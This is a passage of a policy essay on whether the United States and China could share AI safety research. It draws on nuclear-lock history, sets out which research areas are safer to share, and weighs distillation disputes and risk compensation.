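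In the 1990s the United States refused to give China similar help. Newer American locks were more complicated and harder to separate from the design of the weapon, so explaining them could have revealed more about the weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites a lack of earlier contact as another reason. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, but the lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

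Helping China in the 1990s would have been better evidence of goodwill than helping the Soviet Union in the 1960s, because the United States would have given up more. The United States refused to help China in large part because of that greater sacrifice.

### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software. They assess four areas for these risks and conclude that rivals can work together more easily on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations. The first four rows below follow their analysis, and the last two add methods that RAND discusses.

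| Research | Example | Could it improve the rival's AI? | What could it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Hardly | Little, if the rules stay general |
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Hardly, in most cases | Chip designs and data-centre security |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety experiments | Yes, because the same equipment can train stronger models | Details of national computing systems |
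| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Yes, by giving developers a target and better ways to prompt the model | Knowledge of cyberweapons and defences |
| Training on human ratings | Rewarding answers that people prefer | Yes, directly | The developer's training methods |
| Interpretability | Working out what the parts of a model do | Sometimes | How the developer's own models work |

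Evaluations are hard to share safely because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival can use those methods to improve its own. One early method, telling the model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Interpretability research can also improve models. RAND notes that in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but would suit Chinese developers who are short of chips.

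Sharing protocols carries the least risk, and American officials could learn from China, whose three AI regulations in force in early 2025 all required some form of incident reporting. But governments and companies also use international standards to favour their own products, so an agreed protocol may reflect bargaining power more than safety.

Verification research is harder to classify. An inspector who checks the chips in a data centre may also learn how its guards and alarms work, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and exploit it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras set to an agreed resolution. An AI inspection could similarly confirm one figure while revealing little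 else.

Real help with verification research is also modest evidence of peaceful aims, because a state that planned to cheat on a training cap would prefer that no good method of checking existed. The research makes later steps less dangerous by helping each state catch cheating early. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of each area and leave the benefits to later work, so their ranking shows what is safe to share but not what would reassure a rival.

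Telling the rival about its own weaknesses would be more revealing. If American researchers found a flaw in software that ran Chinese power stations, an expansionist government would want to keep it secret for use in a future attack. Reporting the flaw would give up that option, and Chinese engineers could confirm that it was real. But they could not know how many other flaws the Americans had kept secret, so to be reassuring, the Americans would have to report a valuable flaw or many flaws.

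### What the two countries exchange now

Proposals for AI exchanges predate the current talks. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, held a workshop on *confidence-building measures*, steps meant to prevent misunderstandings between rivals. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 covers at most the hotlines and incident sharing.

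Scientists have cooperated more than governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that, across all fields, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American authors' most common foreign partner, though Americans still write most of their safety papers without foreign colleagues. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that research ties held up while policy cooperation collapsed. It notes that Washington renamed its "safety" institutions, and that "safety" implies a shared danger while "security" implies an advantage over others.

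Unofficial meetings, which often include former officials, sit between the two. Western and Chinese scientists at a dialogue in Venice singled out verification as a subject for joint work. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that it and its American partners each published three reports on AI terminology. This work could prevent quarrels over what "human control" or "serious incident" means. *Ahead of Beijing*, by the American specialists Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, describes efforts to find common ground on the danger of losing control of AI, which the three planned to continue at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

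Official exchange is more limited. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, though officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would exchange views on risks and benefits and meet again in November, and EconoTimes still described that meeting as due on 17 November. An exchange of views involves much less than sharing research.

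So far, joint testing has taken place between allies. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024, but Washington and Beijing have announced nothing comparable. One obstacle is that China has no single agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without such agencies, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". RAND was less worried in 2025, because several Chinese institutions already did similar work. Those institutions could discuss methods with Americans, but a government would need an agency with the power to act on test results before it could delay a model because of them.

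Several groups have proposed ways to close this gap. The Center for American Progress wants a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that government experts meet regularly to share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither side would have to make a concession to get one, and talks on export controls would proceed separately. Such an exchange could continue during a dispute over chips, but it would reveal little about either country's aims because neither would give up much.

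RAND's 2026 work on contingency planning has an even more modest goal. It starts from the premise that keeping open the option of later engagement with China serves American interests, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). The history of the nuclear locks supports this. Experts who already know each other can move faster if an accident makes both governments want to cooperate.

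Each side's suspicion of the other's motives also limits how reassuring these talks can be. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it good reason to say less. On the American side, NIPP (2026), a hawkish think tank, argues that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI but is investing in military and technological capabilities to pursue goals that conflict with American ones.

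### The dispute over copying

Many Americans think China is already taking their research without permission. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

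Lim and Kok (2026) reported that month, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that safety talks were continuing regardless. But the dispute makes joint testing harder, because testers and copiers both send a model a large number of questions and record its answers. A company could keep the transcripts and let Chinese testers use a model only on its premises, but then the testers would have to trust the company about which model they were using. Secure testing environments might eventually solve part of this problem. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions that keep the test questions private.

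A published safety method may also seem less generous if China can learn much of what it wants by copying American products. The companies that publish such methods are also open about their competitive aims. Anthropic publishes a great deal of safety research, but its *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. A Chinese official who has read both is unlikely to take the research as a sign that America wants only security.

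### Would safer AI let both sides race faster?

A more serious objection to sharing, raised by RAND, is that giving China the "seatbelts and brakes" for AI might help its organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials likewise feared that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch, increasing the overall danger. In the case of AI, China might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system into its weapons, and that system might set off a crisis.

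Economists call this *risk compensation*. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out its benefits. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. The outcome depends on how much behaviour changes. Suppose a military uses an AI system 100 times a year and one use in 50 causes an accident, for a total of two a year. If a shared method halves the failure rate and use rises to 150, accidents fall to 1.5 a year. If use rises to 250, they increase to 2.5, and the new uses may be more dangerous than the old ones.

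There is little direct evidence on AI. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment were no more reckless when the maximum chance of a setback was 60 per cent than when it was 90 per cent, which suggests that they did not compensate strongly for the lower risk. But the researchers did not test the effect of a new safety method.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI companies suggests that the answer depends on how the developers already behave. If the leader is pacing itself to match safety research, a discovery that advanced that research by three months would let the leader speed up its development by about three months, so the danger would stay roughly the same. If both companies are racing, neither is waiting for safety research, so the same discovery would make them safer without making them faster. Risk compensation should therefore be worst among cautious developers and mildest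 among those already going as fast as they can.

The usual reply to the objection is that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods themselves, so secrecy would only delay them. RAND accepts some of this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to withhold methods that also make models more capable, but a weaker one for methods that only prevent accidents, because China would be running less safe systems during those months, possibly at full speed. If Bessent is right that China will not pause, the case for sharing these safety methods now is stronger.
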